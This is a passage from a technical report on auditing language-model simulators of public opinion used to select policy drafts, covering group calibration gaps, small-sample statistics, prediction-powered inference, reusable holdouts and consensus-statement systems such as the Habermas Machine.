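A group's share affects its gap because a larger group has more influence on which draft wins. A 20% minority therefore ends up with a larger gap than the majority only if the simulator's typical error for the minority is more than twice its typical error for the majority. With errors of 12 points for the minority and 4 for the majority, and a standard deviation of 3 points in average real endorsement, best-of-16 produces gaps of about 10 and 4.5 points, respectively, and the overall gap is 5.7.

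### Where simulators misjudge groups

Four recent projects measured how well language models simulate particular groups. All used ordinary questions rather than optimized proposals, so their results describe errors that exist before selection.

*SIMBENCH* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets of human answers and tests 45 language models on them. A model scores 100 if it predicts the distribution of answers exactly, and 0 if it does no better than dividing people evenly among the options. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8. The researchers also had several of the stronger models predict the answers of specific groups. Compared with predictions for the general population on the same questions, scores fell by 9.9 points for groups defined by religious practice and 5.0 for political affiliation or ideology, but only 1.5 for age and 1.2 for gender. The researchers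 chose questions on which groups differ most, so the drops are probably smaller on typical questions. They did not test combinations such as women aged 30 to 49, because too few people in the datasets belonged to each one.

A newer model still made large errors. Pew Research Center's *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to simulate each respondent in three surveys of 3,398 to 6,700 people. Across nearly 300 questions, the simulated percentages were off by an average of 12.4 points. The error was 16.1 points for Republicans versus 13.6 for Democrats, and 15.1 for Black adults versus 12.5 for White adults. Sampling noise in the human answers adds somewhat more to the error for small groups, but it can't explain the figure for Republicans, because they are a large part of any national sample.

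Many of the errors exaggerated a group's typical opinion. The simulation predicted that 97% of Hispanic adults were at least somewhat likely to follow the World Cup, compared with 43% in reality, and that 86% of Democrats would call billionaires bad for the country, compared with 45% in reality. If an optimizer used such a simulator, a proposal that appeals to the stereotype would score as if almost the whole group welcomed it.

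#### Differences within groups

People in the same group disagree more than simulated people do. *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (Li, Li and Qiu, 2025) measured this with two questions from a 2020 American election survey, on abortion and on unauthorized immigrants. The researchers divided respondents into 395 subgroups by sex, race, education and religion, and asked GPT-4 and three sizes of Llama 3.1 to answer as a member of each. On abortion, GPT-4 and the largest Llama model put more than 95% of the probability on a single answer in 80% of subgroups. Real respondents were that unanimous in 40% of subgroups. On immigration, the share of subgroups was nearly 100% for all but the smallest model, compared with 30% for people.

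The human figures probably overstate real unanimity, because the subgroups average about 16 respondents and a subgroup of one is always unanimous. The real contrast with GPT-4 is therefore probably even larger. But the two smaller Llama models came close to the human figure on abortion, so the size of the effect depends on the model as well as the question.

Li and colleagues suggest that models flatten opinion because training rewards them for matching the likeliest answer. If a share $p_i$ of a group holds opinion $i$ and the model gives that opinion with probability $q_i$, its chance of matching a randomly chosen member is $\sum_i p_i q_i$. The maximum is the largest $p_i$, which the model reaches by always giving the most common answer. Li and colleagues did not test this explanation by training a model. Some related evidence comes from *SIMBENCH*, where training models to follow instructions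 improved their predictions on questions where people mostly agree but worsened them on the questions that divide people most, which contested proposals more closely resemble.

A simulator that gives every member of a group the majority's answer can rank a less popular draft above a more popular one. Suppose a population has five equal groups. Draft A has 52% support in four of them and 10% in the fifth, so its real endorsement is about 44%. Draft B has 65% support in three groups and 45% in two, so its real endorsement is 57%. The simulator predicts 80% for A, which has a majority in four groups, and 60% for B. An optimizer would pick A, and further optimization would favor drafts with bare majorities in as many groups as possible.

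More information about each person only partly solves the problem. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) notes that a language model cannot tell apart people with identical demographic profiles. "Digital twins" are meant to avoid this by giving the model a person's own answers to many questions. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) used twins built from Toubia and colleagues' 500-question survey. In 19 new preregistered studies with 1,784 of the original participants, they compared people with their twins on 164 outcomes. The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of them.

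The correlation between people's answers and their twins' was about 0.20, compared with 0.15 when the model received only demographic information. Individual accuracy barely changed (0.748 against 0.746, where random answers score 0.629). Peng and colleagues also found that the twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes or moderate political views. Some of this may be because the twins' answers stay near the middle, which puts them further from people who give extreme answers. The comparison between groups was exploratory and measured the size of the errors but not their direction, so it doesn't establish whether the twins would overstate or understate, say, poorer people's endorsement of a proposal.

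A simulation can flatten differences of opinion and still match the real average. In the Pew simulation, 62% of people thought abortion should be legal in all or most cases, close to the real 60%. But no simulated person thought it should be illegal in all cases, while 11% of real adults did. An optimizer using this simulation would have had no simulated members of that group to satisfy.

### Carrying out the audit

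#### Choosing the groups

The auditor lists the groups in the written plan before seeing any results, because if enough groups are checked afterwards, some group will show a large gap by chance. The list should include groups defined by opinion, because Hu and colleagues' results suggest that age and gender may be among the easier cases. For a parking policy, the auditor might include people who oppose any new charges, people who distrust the council and people who drive to work, as well as the usual demographic categories.

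An auditor who groups people by opinion has to use questions they answered before seeing the proposals. If the auditor defined a group as "people who reject the proposal", its real endorsement would be zero by definition, and any simulator that predicted some support would appear to overstate it.

One check that needs no new participants is to compare a model's answers for a group with the average of its answers for the subgroups within it. Li and colleagues asked models to answer as "a woman", for example, and also as women of each race, education level and religion, then weighted the detailed answers by each subgroup's share of the population. On abortion, the two results often disagreed. GPT-4's most common answer for personas that specified gender, race, education and religion was that the law should allow abortion only in cases of rape, incest or danger to the woman's life. For less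 detailed personas, it was that abortion should always be a personal choice. A simulator with this fault will give different group scores depending on how much detail the profiles contain. Simulating each panel member separately, as Pew did, avoids the inconsistency because every group figure is an average over the same simulated people, but their answers may still be inaccurate.

#### Means, curves and slopes

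For each group, the auditor compares the mean simulated endorsement with the percentage of real members who endorse the same proposals. The sign of the difference matters because, in the overall average, overstated approval in one group can cancel understated approval in another.

A calibration curve gives more detail. The auditor sorts the predictions for a group from low to high, divides them into ranges and plots the observed approval rate against the average prediction in each range. If the simulator is calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal. Medical researchers summarize the curve with a logistic regression, which *Estimation of required sample size for external validation of risk models* sets out. For a predicted approval probability $s$, it is

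$$\text{logit}\,P(\text{endorse}) = a + b\,\text{logit}(s)$$

where $\text{logit}(s) = \log\big(s/(1-s)\big)$. A calibrated simulator has an intercept $a$ of 0 and a slope $b$ of 1. To measure general overstatement or understatement, the auditor fixes $b$ at 1 and estimates $a$ again.

A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme. With an intercept of 0 and a slope of 0.5, people endorse proposals 75% of the time when the simulator predicts 90%, and 25% of the time when it predicts 10%. These errors can cancel on random candidates but not among winners, as with the earlier simulator that understated how much people's support varies. A low slope on random candidates is therefore an early warning of a gap among winners. A simulator that treats groups as nearly unanimous would tend to have a slope below 1.

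A simulator can have a calibration slope of 1 and still overstate every group's approval, so the slope is not enough by itself. In the 2020 proceedings *Methods for Evaluation of medical prediction Models, Tests And Biomarkers*, Stevens and Poppe report that 17 of 33 validation papers used the slope as their only measure of calibration. Slopes are also hard to estimate in small groups. *External validation of clinical prediction models* simulated tests of a well-calibrated diagnostic model on about 460 patients, of whom about 100 had the disease. The 95% confidence intervals for the slope were 0.46 wide on average, so an interval would often include both 1 and 0.8.

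Estimating a full calibration curve takes even more data. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)* recommends that the curve at least be precise near the probabilities that affect decisions. If a council adopts proposals with 60% approval, the auditor should collect most of the answers on proposals with predicted approval near 60%.

The regression cannot use predictions of exactly 0% or 100% because their logits are infinite. Simulators that flatten opinion often produce such predictions. In the Pew simulation, nearly half the questions had at least one answer that no simulated person chose. The auditor can add half a vote to each side before calculating a percentage, or fit a straight line to the percentages instead of their logits.

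#### Comparing random and selected proposals

The auditor repeats these comparisons for random candidates and winners. The figures below break the earlier example, in which the overall gap grew from 3 points to 9, into a majority of 80% and a minority of 20%.

| Group | Random: simulated | Random: real | Selected: simulated | Selected: real | Growth in gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 54 | 51 | 68 | 63 | 2 |
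| Minority | 54 | 51 | 68 | 43 | 22 |
| Everyone | 54 | 51 | 68 | 59 | 6 |

The simulator looked equally accurate for both groups on random candidates, so an audit limited to random candidates would have found nothing unusual. Selection then raised real endorsement by 12 points in the majority and lowered it by 8 points in the minority. Overall, real endorsement rose by 8 points.

To test whether selection affected the groups differently, the auditor adds the group to the mixed-effects model from earlier:

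`gap ~ arm * group + (arm | person) + (arm * group | question)`

The coefficient on the interaction between `arm` and `group` measures how much more the gap grew in one group than in the other, here by 20 points. The question term allows the simulator's error about each group to vary from question to question. Testing each group separately is not a substitute, because a significant gap in a large group and a non-significant gap in a small one may be the same size. When groups overlap, the auditor can fit one model per group, comparing that group's members with everyone else.

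### Summary scores and overlapping groups

Researchers often condense a calibration curve into the *expected calibration error* (ECE). They divide $n$ predictions into bins, take the absolute difference between the average prediction $\bar{s}_b$ and the observed approval rate $\bar{y}_b$ in each bin, and average the differences in proportion to the number of answers $n_b$:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\bar{s}_b - \bar{y}_b\big|$$

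Because the differences are absolute, chance errors in different bins add up instead of canceling. *V-ECE* (2026) points out that the resulting ECE is positive even for a perfectly calibrated model. Suppose a perfect simulator's predictions are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. With ten bins, its ECE would average about 7 points for 200 people and about 2 points for 2,000. Comparing raw ECEs would therefore make the simulator look less reliable for small groups even if it were equally good for all of them.

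Using fewer bins reduces the noise, but opposite errors within a wide bin can cancel. *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (2024) finds that the best number of bins grows with the cube root of the sample size and that its bound on the bias shrinks at the same rate, so halving the bound takes about eight times as many answers. The method in *V-ECE* estimates the correction on one part of the data and evaluates it on another, so a poor estimate lowers the measured error. This avoids the upward bias but may miss real miscalibration in a small group. A simpler safeguard is to generate artificial answers from the simulator's own probabilities, with the same number of people per group, and see how large an ECE arises by chance.

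The spread of gaps between groups has a similar bias. *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026) reports the range of signed errors across groups, which is the distance between the most overstated and most understated groups. This range is useful because it keeps the direction of each error, but ten separate groups of 200 people with approval near 50% would show a range of about 11 points even if the simulator were right about all of them.

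#### Multicalibration

A simulator can pass separate audits for women, men, rural residents and urban residents and still misestimate approval in every combination of gender and residence. Suppose it overstates approval by 20 points among rural women and urban men, and understates it by 20 points among rural men and urban women. If these four groups are the same size, the errors cancel, and the gaps for women, men, rural residents and urban residents are all zero.

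*Multicalibration* is a stricter standard that would exclude this case. Guy, Haimovich and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring multi-calibration*, define it as calibration in several subpopulations at once. These can overlap, so one person may count as a woman, a rural resident and a rural woman. Each subpopulation must endorse proposals at the predicted rate, at every level of predicted approval.

The number of groups soon exceeds what a survey can support. *Sample Complexity of Uniform Convergence for Multicalibration* (2020) analyses the problem in terms of cells, each combining a group with a range of predictions, and its proof requires a large enough sample in every cell. Li and colleagues' election survey had 6,475 respondents and 395 subgroups, so dividing each subgroup into ten ranges of predictions would leave fewer than two people per cell on average. Guy and colleagues weight each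 group by its signal-to-noise ratio to reduce the influence of noisy groups, and found that their measure became noisy without these weights. The weighting suits an overall score, but it can give little influence to a small group with a serious problem, so the auditor should report that group separately.

For a system that selects proposals, predictions should also be correct in each group at every level of the *overall* score, because the optimizer maximizes that score. A simulator might be calibrated for shift workers across all drafts but overstate their approval of the drafts that everyone else likes most.

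### What small groups can show

An auditor who tests ten groups separately at the 5% level has a 40% chance of at least one false alarm if the tests are independent and there are no real gaps. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% among the ten tests, which keeps that chance at or below 5% even when groups overlap, but it raises the minimum detectable gap from 2.80 standard errors to 3.65. For 200 people near 50% approval, the standard error is 3.54 points, so the minimum detectable gap is about 13 points.

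The last column below gives the smallest detectable *growth* in a group's gap when the same people judge one random and one selected proposal and their two answers have a correlation of 0.3. All figures are in percentage points.

| People in the group | Gap, one group tested | Gap, ten groups tested | Growth in gap, ten groups tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | 26 | 31 |
| 100 | 14 | 18 | 22 |
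| 200 | 10 | 13 | 15 |
| 500 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 6 | 7 |

A group of 200 is enough to detect the 22-point growth in the example, but detecting a 5-point gap takes about 1,330 people in each group. These figures apply to the proposals tested, and conclusions about future proposals also require enough questions.

#### Oversampling

A random sample of 1,000 people includes about 50 from a group that makes up 5% of the population. The auditor can instead recruit 200 from that group and 800 from everyone else, then weight the answers to match population shares when calculating the overall average. The group's minimum detectable gap falls from 26 points to 13, while the standard error of the overall average rises only from 1.58 points to 1.69. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) describes a similar step. To save money, the researchers simulated 6,700 of the 8,512 respondents to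 one survey, but they kept every non-Hispanic Asian adult and adjusted the weights afterwards.

#### Partial pooling

Auditors cannot always recruit more people, and an auditor who reports the worst of ten groups also faces a winner's curse. With 200 people per group, even a perfect simulator would appear to overstate endorsement by about 5 points in the worst group, purely by chance.

Partial pooling reduces this problem by moving each group's estimate toward the average across groups. The weight on the group's own result is $\tau^2/(\tau^2 + \text{SE}^2)$, where $\tau$ is the standard deviation of the true gaps between groups and SE is the standard error of the group's estimate. Suppose the average gap is 4 points and $\tau$ is 5. A group of 50 people with an observed gap of 20 points gets a weight of one third, so its pooled estimate is about 9 points. With 200 people, the weight is two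 thirds and the estimate is about 15 points.

Partially pooled estimates are more accurate on average across groups, but they can hide the failure the audit is meant to find. If the simulator is accurate for nine groups and off by 20 points for the tenth, pooling pulls the tenth group's estimate toward the others and understates a real gap. The auditor should therefore publish the unpooled figures as well. It also helps to pool groups that are expected to be similar, such as several religious communities, instead of pooling them all toward the majority. With only a few groups, the data provide little information about $\tau$, the spread between groups, so the auditor should check whether other plausible values change the conclusion.

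#### Claims an auditor can make

When a group of 50 people shows no significant gap, the study has found no clear evidence of one. But after correction it could reliably detect only gaps of 26 points or more, so the auditor cannot conclude that the simulator treats the group fairly.

Showing that a group's gap is small requires an equivalence test. With 200 people in the group and a true gap of zero, the tightest limit an auditor could confirm 80% of the time is about 10 points. An auditor can claim that all ten groups are within the limit only if every group passes, so the tests need no correction for false alarms. But if each group independently has an 80% chance of passing, all ten pass only 11% of the time. Raising that to 80% requires a limit of about 14 points.

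Merging small groups makes the estimates more precise, but they then describe only the merged group. A simulator can look accurate for "religious minorities" and still be wrong about both Muslims and Hindus, because opposite errors can cancel. When a group is too small to measure but a proposal could seriously affect it, the auditor can report the simulator's calibration for that group as unknown and recommend asking its members directly before anyone adopts the proposal.

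## Using scarce human answers well and keeping a panel held out

Human answers cost more than simulated ones, which are nearly free. A developer with a few hundred human answers can use them to correct the simulated ones, to train the simulator, to choose among finalists, or to test the finished system. Using the same answers for more than one of these purposes usually biases the result.

### Correcting simulated answers with a human sample

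Prediction-powered inference estimates an average from many predictions and a few real observations. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) applies it to many kinds of estimate. For a simple average, it is the same as the difference estimator, an older survey method.

Suppose a town wants to know what share of its residents endorse a draft policy that an optimizer selected. The calculation has four steps.

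1. The simulator predicts a yes or a no for each of 10,000 residents. The average is 65% yes.
2. The town asks 400 other residents, drawn at random from the same population, and 60% endorse the draft. The simulator predicts 66% for the same 400 people, so its error is 6 points.
3. Subtracting the error from the first average gives an estimate of 59%.
4. The 95% confidence interval is

$$59\% \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_{f-Y}^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_f^2}{N}}$$

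Here $n$ is 400, $N$ is 10,000, $\sigma_{f-Y}$ is the standard deviation of the simulator's error from person to person, and $\sigma_f$ is the standard deviation of its predictions. If the simulator correctly predicts the answers of 80% of the 400 people, the interval is 59% plus or minus 4.4 points. The human answers alone would give 60% plus or minus 4.8 points, so the simulator improves precision as much as surveying about 67 more people would. The error from the second step is also an estimate of this draft's post-selection gap, 6 points plus or minus 4.3.

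If the simulator is right about only 70% of people, the margin grows to 5.4 points and the 400 human answers become only as informative as 314 would be without it, so the town would do better to ignore the simulator. When approval is near 50%, yes-or-no predictions help only if they are right for more than three quarters of people.

*PPI++* (Angelopoulos, 2023) avoids this loss by multiplying every prediction by a weight $\lambda$. A weight of 1 gives the calculation above, and a weight of 0 removes the simulator's predictions. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed weight, even if the predictions are biased. With the best weight, the margin in the example is 4.0 points for the simulator that is right 80% of the time and 4.5 points for the one that is right 70%.

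The saving then depends on the correlation $\rho$ between people's answers and the predictions for those same people. With plenty of simulated answers, $n$ human answers are as informative as $n/(1-\rho^2)$ would be without the simulation.

| Correlation | What 400 human answers are worth |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 417 |
| 0.4 | 476 |
| 0.6 | 625 |
| 0.8 | 1,111 |

The digital twins that Peng and colleagues tested correlated at about 0.20 with their human counterparts, so they would add the equivalent of 17 people.

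*Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* found similarly small savings on three survey questions, about daily calorie intake, living standards and the Supreme Court. Without correction, four ways of simulating the answers were off by 35% to 86% of the true value on average. Correcting them with 100 human answers and a tuned weight on the simulated answers reduced this to 3% to 5%. Most of the improvement came from the human answers, because the tuned weights averaged only 0.05 to 0.3. Adding the simulator was equivalent to collecting 1% to 14% more human answers. When the weight was fixed at 1, adding it was equivalent to losing 14% to 73% of them. The study used small language models, and better simulators could save more human answers.

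#### How many people a simulator is worth

*How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (Huang, Wu and Wang, 2025) estimates how many people a simulator is worth on a new question that nobody has answered. The method starts with questions people have already answered. For each one, it computes a confidence interval from $k$ simulated answers and checks whether the interval contains the human average. When $k$ is small, the intervals are wide and usually contain it. As $k$ grows, they narrow around the simulator's average and start to miss the human average. The estimate is the largest $k$ at which the intervals still contain the human average often enough, adjusted because the method deliberately widens the intervals somewhat.

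On 385 opinion questions, GPT-4o's simulated answers were about as informative as answers from 58 people, the highest figure among the eight models tested. When the models simulated pupils answering school mathematics questions, each model's answers were only as informative as those of about 20 pupils or fewer. None of the models was newer than GPT-5 mini. For a yes-or-no question near 50% approval, a sample of 58 people gives a margin of error of about 13 points, but a developer who computes the margin from 10,000 simulated answers would report 1 point.

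Huang and colleagues' figure of fifty-eight people, which may seem large next to the small savings from prediction-powered inference, assumes that the simulator's error on a new question will be about as large as on the old ones. Prediction-powered inference doesn't assume this, so it has to measure the error with new human answers. The assumption is doubtful for winning proposals because of the winner's curse. A developer could use past winners as the old questions, provided that the new winners come from the same system under the same selection pressure.

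### The human sample must cover the selected proposals

Prediction-powered inference requires the human sample and the simulated answers to come from the same distribution. Angelopoulos and colleagues extend it to certain kinds of known difference between the two. The extension is hard to apply to best-of-N winners, though, because a random sample of candidates contains few or none of them.

In the running example, random candidates had 54% simulated and 51% real endorsement, and winners had 68% simulated and 59% real. A developer who learns the correction from random candidates subtracts 3 points from 68% and reports 65%. That is 6 points too high, which is the entire overoptimization gap. More human answers about random candidates only make the wrong figure look more certain. With 2,000 of them, the developer would report 65% plus or minus about 2 points.

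Even after asking people about the winner, the developer will overestimate its real endorsement if the simulated average comes from the selection run. The winner scored 68% in that run, partly through luck, and 65% when re-scored. If the simulator then scores each panel member afresh and the measured error is 6 points, the developer has to subtract it from 65%, which gives 59%. Subtracting it from 68% gives 62%, which is too high.

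A developer with 300 winning proposals can ask people to judge a random 100, then use the simulation's average error on those to correct the simulated average for all 300.

A single correction for everyone can also make some groups' figures worse. In the earlier audit example, the winners' simulated endorsement was 68% in both groups, while real endorsement was 63% in the majority and 43% in the minority. Subtracting the overall gap of 9 points gives 59% for both, which moves the majority's figure from 5 points too high to 4 points too low and leaves the minority's 16 points too high. In *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, one overall correction reduced the error in six of the seven groups listed but raised it for women from 4.6% to 7.3%.

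### Dividing human answers between training and correction

A developer can also fine-tune the simulator by continuing its training on human answers. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* tested how to divide 1,000 answers to the calorie question between fine-tuning and correction. The error was lowest with 20% for fine-tuning and 80% for correction. Using 80% for fine-tuning made the corrected estimate more precise, but its error was larger and the results were less certain. The researchers recommend keeping most answers for correction when the goal is a population average, and using them all for fine-tuning when the goal is the best simulator for follow-up questions. The experiment covered one question, so the 20% figure may not apply elsewhere.

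The answers used to train the simulator have to be separate from those used to correct its estimates. A simulator that has memorized its training answers makes no errors on them, so a correction based on those answers would be zero even if the simulator did badly on everyone else. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) trains on most of the answers, measures the error on the rest, and repeats this with different splits until every answer has been used for both. This gives more precise results than setting aside a fixed part for training.

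Rotation is less useful when the simulator selects proposals. Fine-tuning changes the simulator's scores and therefore which proposals win. Answers collected beforehand are about other proposals, so the developer cannot use them to measure the simulator's error on the new winners. The developer has to fine-tune the simulator, then freeze it, run the selection and ask new people about the winning proposals.

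Fine-tuning on a few human responses can make simulated people more varied. *Can Finetuing LLMs on Small Human Samples Increase Heterogeneity* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2025) used an experiment in which 929 Americans played attackers choosing between two guarded targets. The participants gave 340 different combinations of beliefs about where the defences were, while GPT-4.1, simulating the same people, gave only 19. After fine-tuning on about 30 human responses, the model gave more than 200, and the distance between the simulated and human distributions fell by at least half in every ethnic group.

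None of the fine-tuned models reliably reproduced the human data's regression coefficients, which describe how the experimental conditions changed people's answers. This matters for selection because an optimizer depends on how changes to a proposal affect approval. A simulator can produce a realistic spread of opinion and still mispredict which of two drafts people prefer.

### Shrinking the winner's score

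A developer with no human answers about the winner may try to correct its score with shrinkage, which moves an extreme score toward the average, as partial pooling does with group estimates. In the running example, suppose that among random candidates rated by humans, each extra point of simulated endorsement goes with 0.57 extra points of real endorsement. The winner scored 14 points above the average candidate, so the developer adds 8 points to the average real endorsement of 51% and gets 59%, which matches the winner's real endorsement.

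The method needs those human ratings because simulated scores alone aren't enough to determine how much of their variation reflects real differences in endorsement. It also assumes that the relationship between simulated and real endorsement among ordinary candidates still holds at the winner's score. In the earlier example with three kinds of draft, each extra simulated point corresponded to 0.95 real points across the generator's output. Shrinkage would therefore lower the score of the draft that hides its costs only from 65% to 64%, although its real endorsement was 30%.

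### Choosing among finalists with human ratings

People can help select the winner, but the winner's curse affects their ratings too. Suppose a simulator narrows 100 drafts to five finalists, and a separate group of about 200 people judges each one. Each approval rate then has a standard error of about 3.5 points. If all five are equally popular, the highest measured rate will overstate the draft's true approval by about 4 points on average.

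*Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2023) gives a correction for this situation. A finalist wins only if its rating exceeds the runner-up's, so the winner's possible ratings follow a normal distribution cut off at the runner-up's rating. The corrected estimate is the true endorsement for which the observed rating would be the median of that distribution, and it is equally likely to be too high or too low. Replacing the median with the 2.5% and 97.5% points gives the ends of a *conditional* confidence interval.

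The table shows the 95% intervals for a winner rated at 64%.

| Method | Runner-up at 54% | Runner-up at 62% |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary interval | 57 to 71 | 57 to 71 |
| Conditional interval | 57 to 71 | 41 to 70 |
| Hybrid interval | 57 to 71 | 53 to 71 |

When the winner leads by 10 points, the cutoff hardly matters and the estimate stays at 64%. With a 2-point lead, the corrected estimate is 61%, and the conditional interval extends down to 41% because a much less popular draft could also have won narrowly by luck. According to *Valuing Winners* (2026), these intervals can be infinitely long when the best options are close.

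The hybrid method first computes a very cautious interval that is valid for all the finalists at once, then restricts the conditional calculation to values inside it, so the final interval can't be wider than the cautious one. The conditional interval contains the true value at least 95% of the time whichever finalist wins, while the hybrid interval does so only on average across the possible winners. Andrews and colleagues consider this average guarantee sufficient for most purposes.

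The correction is larger when the leading candidates' estimates are closer together. In one of their applications, a job-training program at one of 13 American sites had raised participants' earnings by more than $6,500, but a replication at 12 other sites found no gain. Selection seems to explain little of that difference, because the first site's lead was so large that the correction changed its estimate by $3 at most. In another application, to neighborhoods chosen for children's later incomes, the average estimated benefit fell from 12.3 percentile points without correction to 10.3 with the hybrid method and 8.2 with the conditional one. The average interval was 1.1 points wide without correction, 3.6 with the hybrid method and 21.5 with the conditional one.

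Bakshi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity*, get shorter intervals by adding a controlled amount of randomness to the selection. They report that the randomized selection still chooses nearly as well as taking the top scorers.

#### Why this cannot repair a simulator

Andrews and colleagues assume that each option's estimate is unbiased and approximately normal, with a known standard error. Approval rates from random samples of people meet these conditions well enough. Simulated scores may not, because their standard errors leave out the error that remains after re-scoring.

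Applying the method to simulated scores can therefore create false confidence. With 10,000 simulated votes per draft, each score has a standard error of at most 0.5 points. A draft that leads by 2 points looks like a clear winner, so the method barely changes its score and gives it a margin of error of about 1 point. The draft that hides its costs would still appear to have about 65% endorsement.

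#### A further panel

The simplest way to get an unbiased estimate is to ask new people about the chosen finalist. Andrews and colleagues object that setting data aside makes the selection worse. In simulations based on the job-training trial, choosing with half the data lowered the average benefit of the selected site by more than 25%.

Holding out a panel may weaken selection less when the candidates are proposals. Suppose 1,500 people are available and the five finalists' real endorsement has a standard deviation of 4 points. If all 1,500 help choose, the winner's endorsement is on average 3.8 points higher than a typical finalist's. If 1,000 help choose and the other 500 judge only the winner, that average advantage falls to 3.5 points, but the developer gets an unbiased estimate of the winner's endorsement with a margin of error of about 4 points. The held-out panel also works when the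 finalists are nearly tied, which is when the conditional interval is least useful.

### When a panel becomes training data

Developers usually ask a panel about a system's proposals, change the prompt or the simulator, and ask again. Once the panel's answers guide the next version, they have become training data, even if nobody fine-tunes a model on them.

Small choices based on the same panel can add up to a large error in measured approval. Suppose a policy has 20 clauses, each with two wordings that are equally popular in the population. The wording of each clause changes 4% of people's verdicts on the policy, with equal numbers going each way. In a panel of 200, one wording will seem better by chance, typically by about a point. If the effects add up, a developer who always keeps the wording that does better in the panel raises the policy's measured approval by about 11 points without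 changing its real approval.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) demonstrates the same effect with artificial data. The experiment used 10,000 training cases and 10,000 holdout cases, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label. An analyst kept attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, then combined the best 500 into a classifier. The classifier scored more than 63% on the holdout cases, although no classifier could beat 50% on new cases. The holdout cases had helped choose the attributes, so they were no longer an independent test of the classifier.

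Correcting for multiple tests is easy when the analyst lists every test in advance, but much harder here because each test depends on the results of earlier ones.

#### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues restrict what the analyst learns from the holdout data. For each question, their algorithm, Thresholdout, compares the training result with the holdout result. If the two are close, it returns the training result, so the analyst learns only that they are close. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the holdout result with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, the algorithm stops answering. In the experiment with random labels, Thresholdout prevented the false result.

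Dwork and colleagues note that their guarantee holds for any source of candidate estimates, so a simulator's prediction could replace the first result, the one from training data. A developer would submit a predicted approval rate to an independent custodian of the panel's answers. If the prediction was close enough, the custodian would confirm it without using any of the budget. Otherwise, the custodian would return a noisy correction.

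The formal guarantee requires far more data than a survey can provide. Under the formula from Dwork and colleagues, keeping 100 results within 10 points of the truth with 95% confidence takes more than a million people, even with a budget of one. They used much looser settings in their experiment and do not intend the proof's settings for direct use. Limiting what developers see could still help with a panel of 500, but the guarantee would not apply.

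The method also assumes that the data already exist and stay the same. This holds when a developer tests many versions of a simulator against stored human judgments of a fixed set of proposals. It holds less well for new proposals, because people have to judge each one and their opinions may change as they read more drafts on the same subject. Reusing the panel then saves recruitment costs, but the developer still has to pay for the new answers.

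#### Fresh panels and sealed samples

For endorsement studies, dividing people by purpose is usually simpler. The developer can ask a development panel as many questions as they like, and the results count as training data. Each release gets its own panel of people who have not judged earlier versions. The developer can add that panel's answers to the development data afterwards, but can't use them as a test again.

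A developer can still repeat the test until the system passes, even with a fresh panel each time. Suppose a system needs approval from 60% of the panel, and the real endorsement rate for its proposal is 58%. A panel of 500 will wrongly pass it about 18% of the time. Over five fresh panels, the chance of at least one pass is about 63%. The developer should register each test before it starts and publish every result, including failures.

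A sealed final sample provides a stronger check. Someone outside the development team recruits the participants, keeps their identities and answers private, and runs the planned analysis once on the frozen system. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) proposes a similar division for scientific data, where researchers explore one set and use a protected set to confirm findings before publication. If the developer changes the system because of the final result, the next version needs a new sample.

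The sealed answers should also stay out of language models' training data. Wang and colleagues chose their experiment partly because its data had never been public, and they got the data directly from the researchers who ran it. If a final sample's answers appear online, a later simulator may have been trained on them, and its success on those proposals would not show that it can predict people's answers to new ones.

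## Checks run on systems that write consensus statements

Several research groups have built systems that read people's opinions, write candidate statements and use a model to select the ones it predicts will win the most agreement. Real people judged the selected statements for three of the four systems below, and only a language model judged them for the fourth. None of the main reports compares predicted with real endorsement for the selected statements, so the overoptimization gap is unknown for all four. The earliest study measured one part of the gap, the real gain from selection, and found that it was modest.

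Most of the human data come from 2022 to 2024, and newer work doesn't seem to have replaced them. Tessler and colleagues write in their 2026 essay on AI mediation that there has been relatively little empirical work on how well language models support deliberation.

### What each system optimizes

In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022), Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues asked groups of four or five people in the UK for short opinions on questions such as whether to lower the speed limit. A fine-tuned version of Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters, then wrote 16 candidate statements from each group's opinions. A reward model used one member's opinion and a candidate statement to score how likely that member was to agree. The researchers had trained it on 10,434 pairs of statements that participants had rated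 at least two points apart on a seven-point scale.

A welfare function combined the members' scores $u_1, \dots, u_n$ into one number for the group:

$$W_\alpha = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i^{\,1-\alpha}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

The parameter $\alpha$ controls how much the least satisfied members count. At $\alpha = 0$ the formula gives the average score, which Bakker and colleagues used in their main experiments. As $\alpha$ grows, the result approaches the lowest score in the group, so the system selects the statement that the group's most reluctant member dislikes least.

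The Habermas Machine grew out of this work. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (*Science*, 2024), Tessler, Bakker and colleagues explain that a reward model predicts the rankings used in the machine's simulated election, and that near-identical candidates don't split the vote. Errors in the predicted rankings can still affect the result. Participants then rank several of the machine's statements themselves and criticize the winner, and the machine writes revised statements in response.

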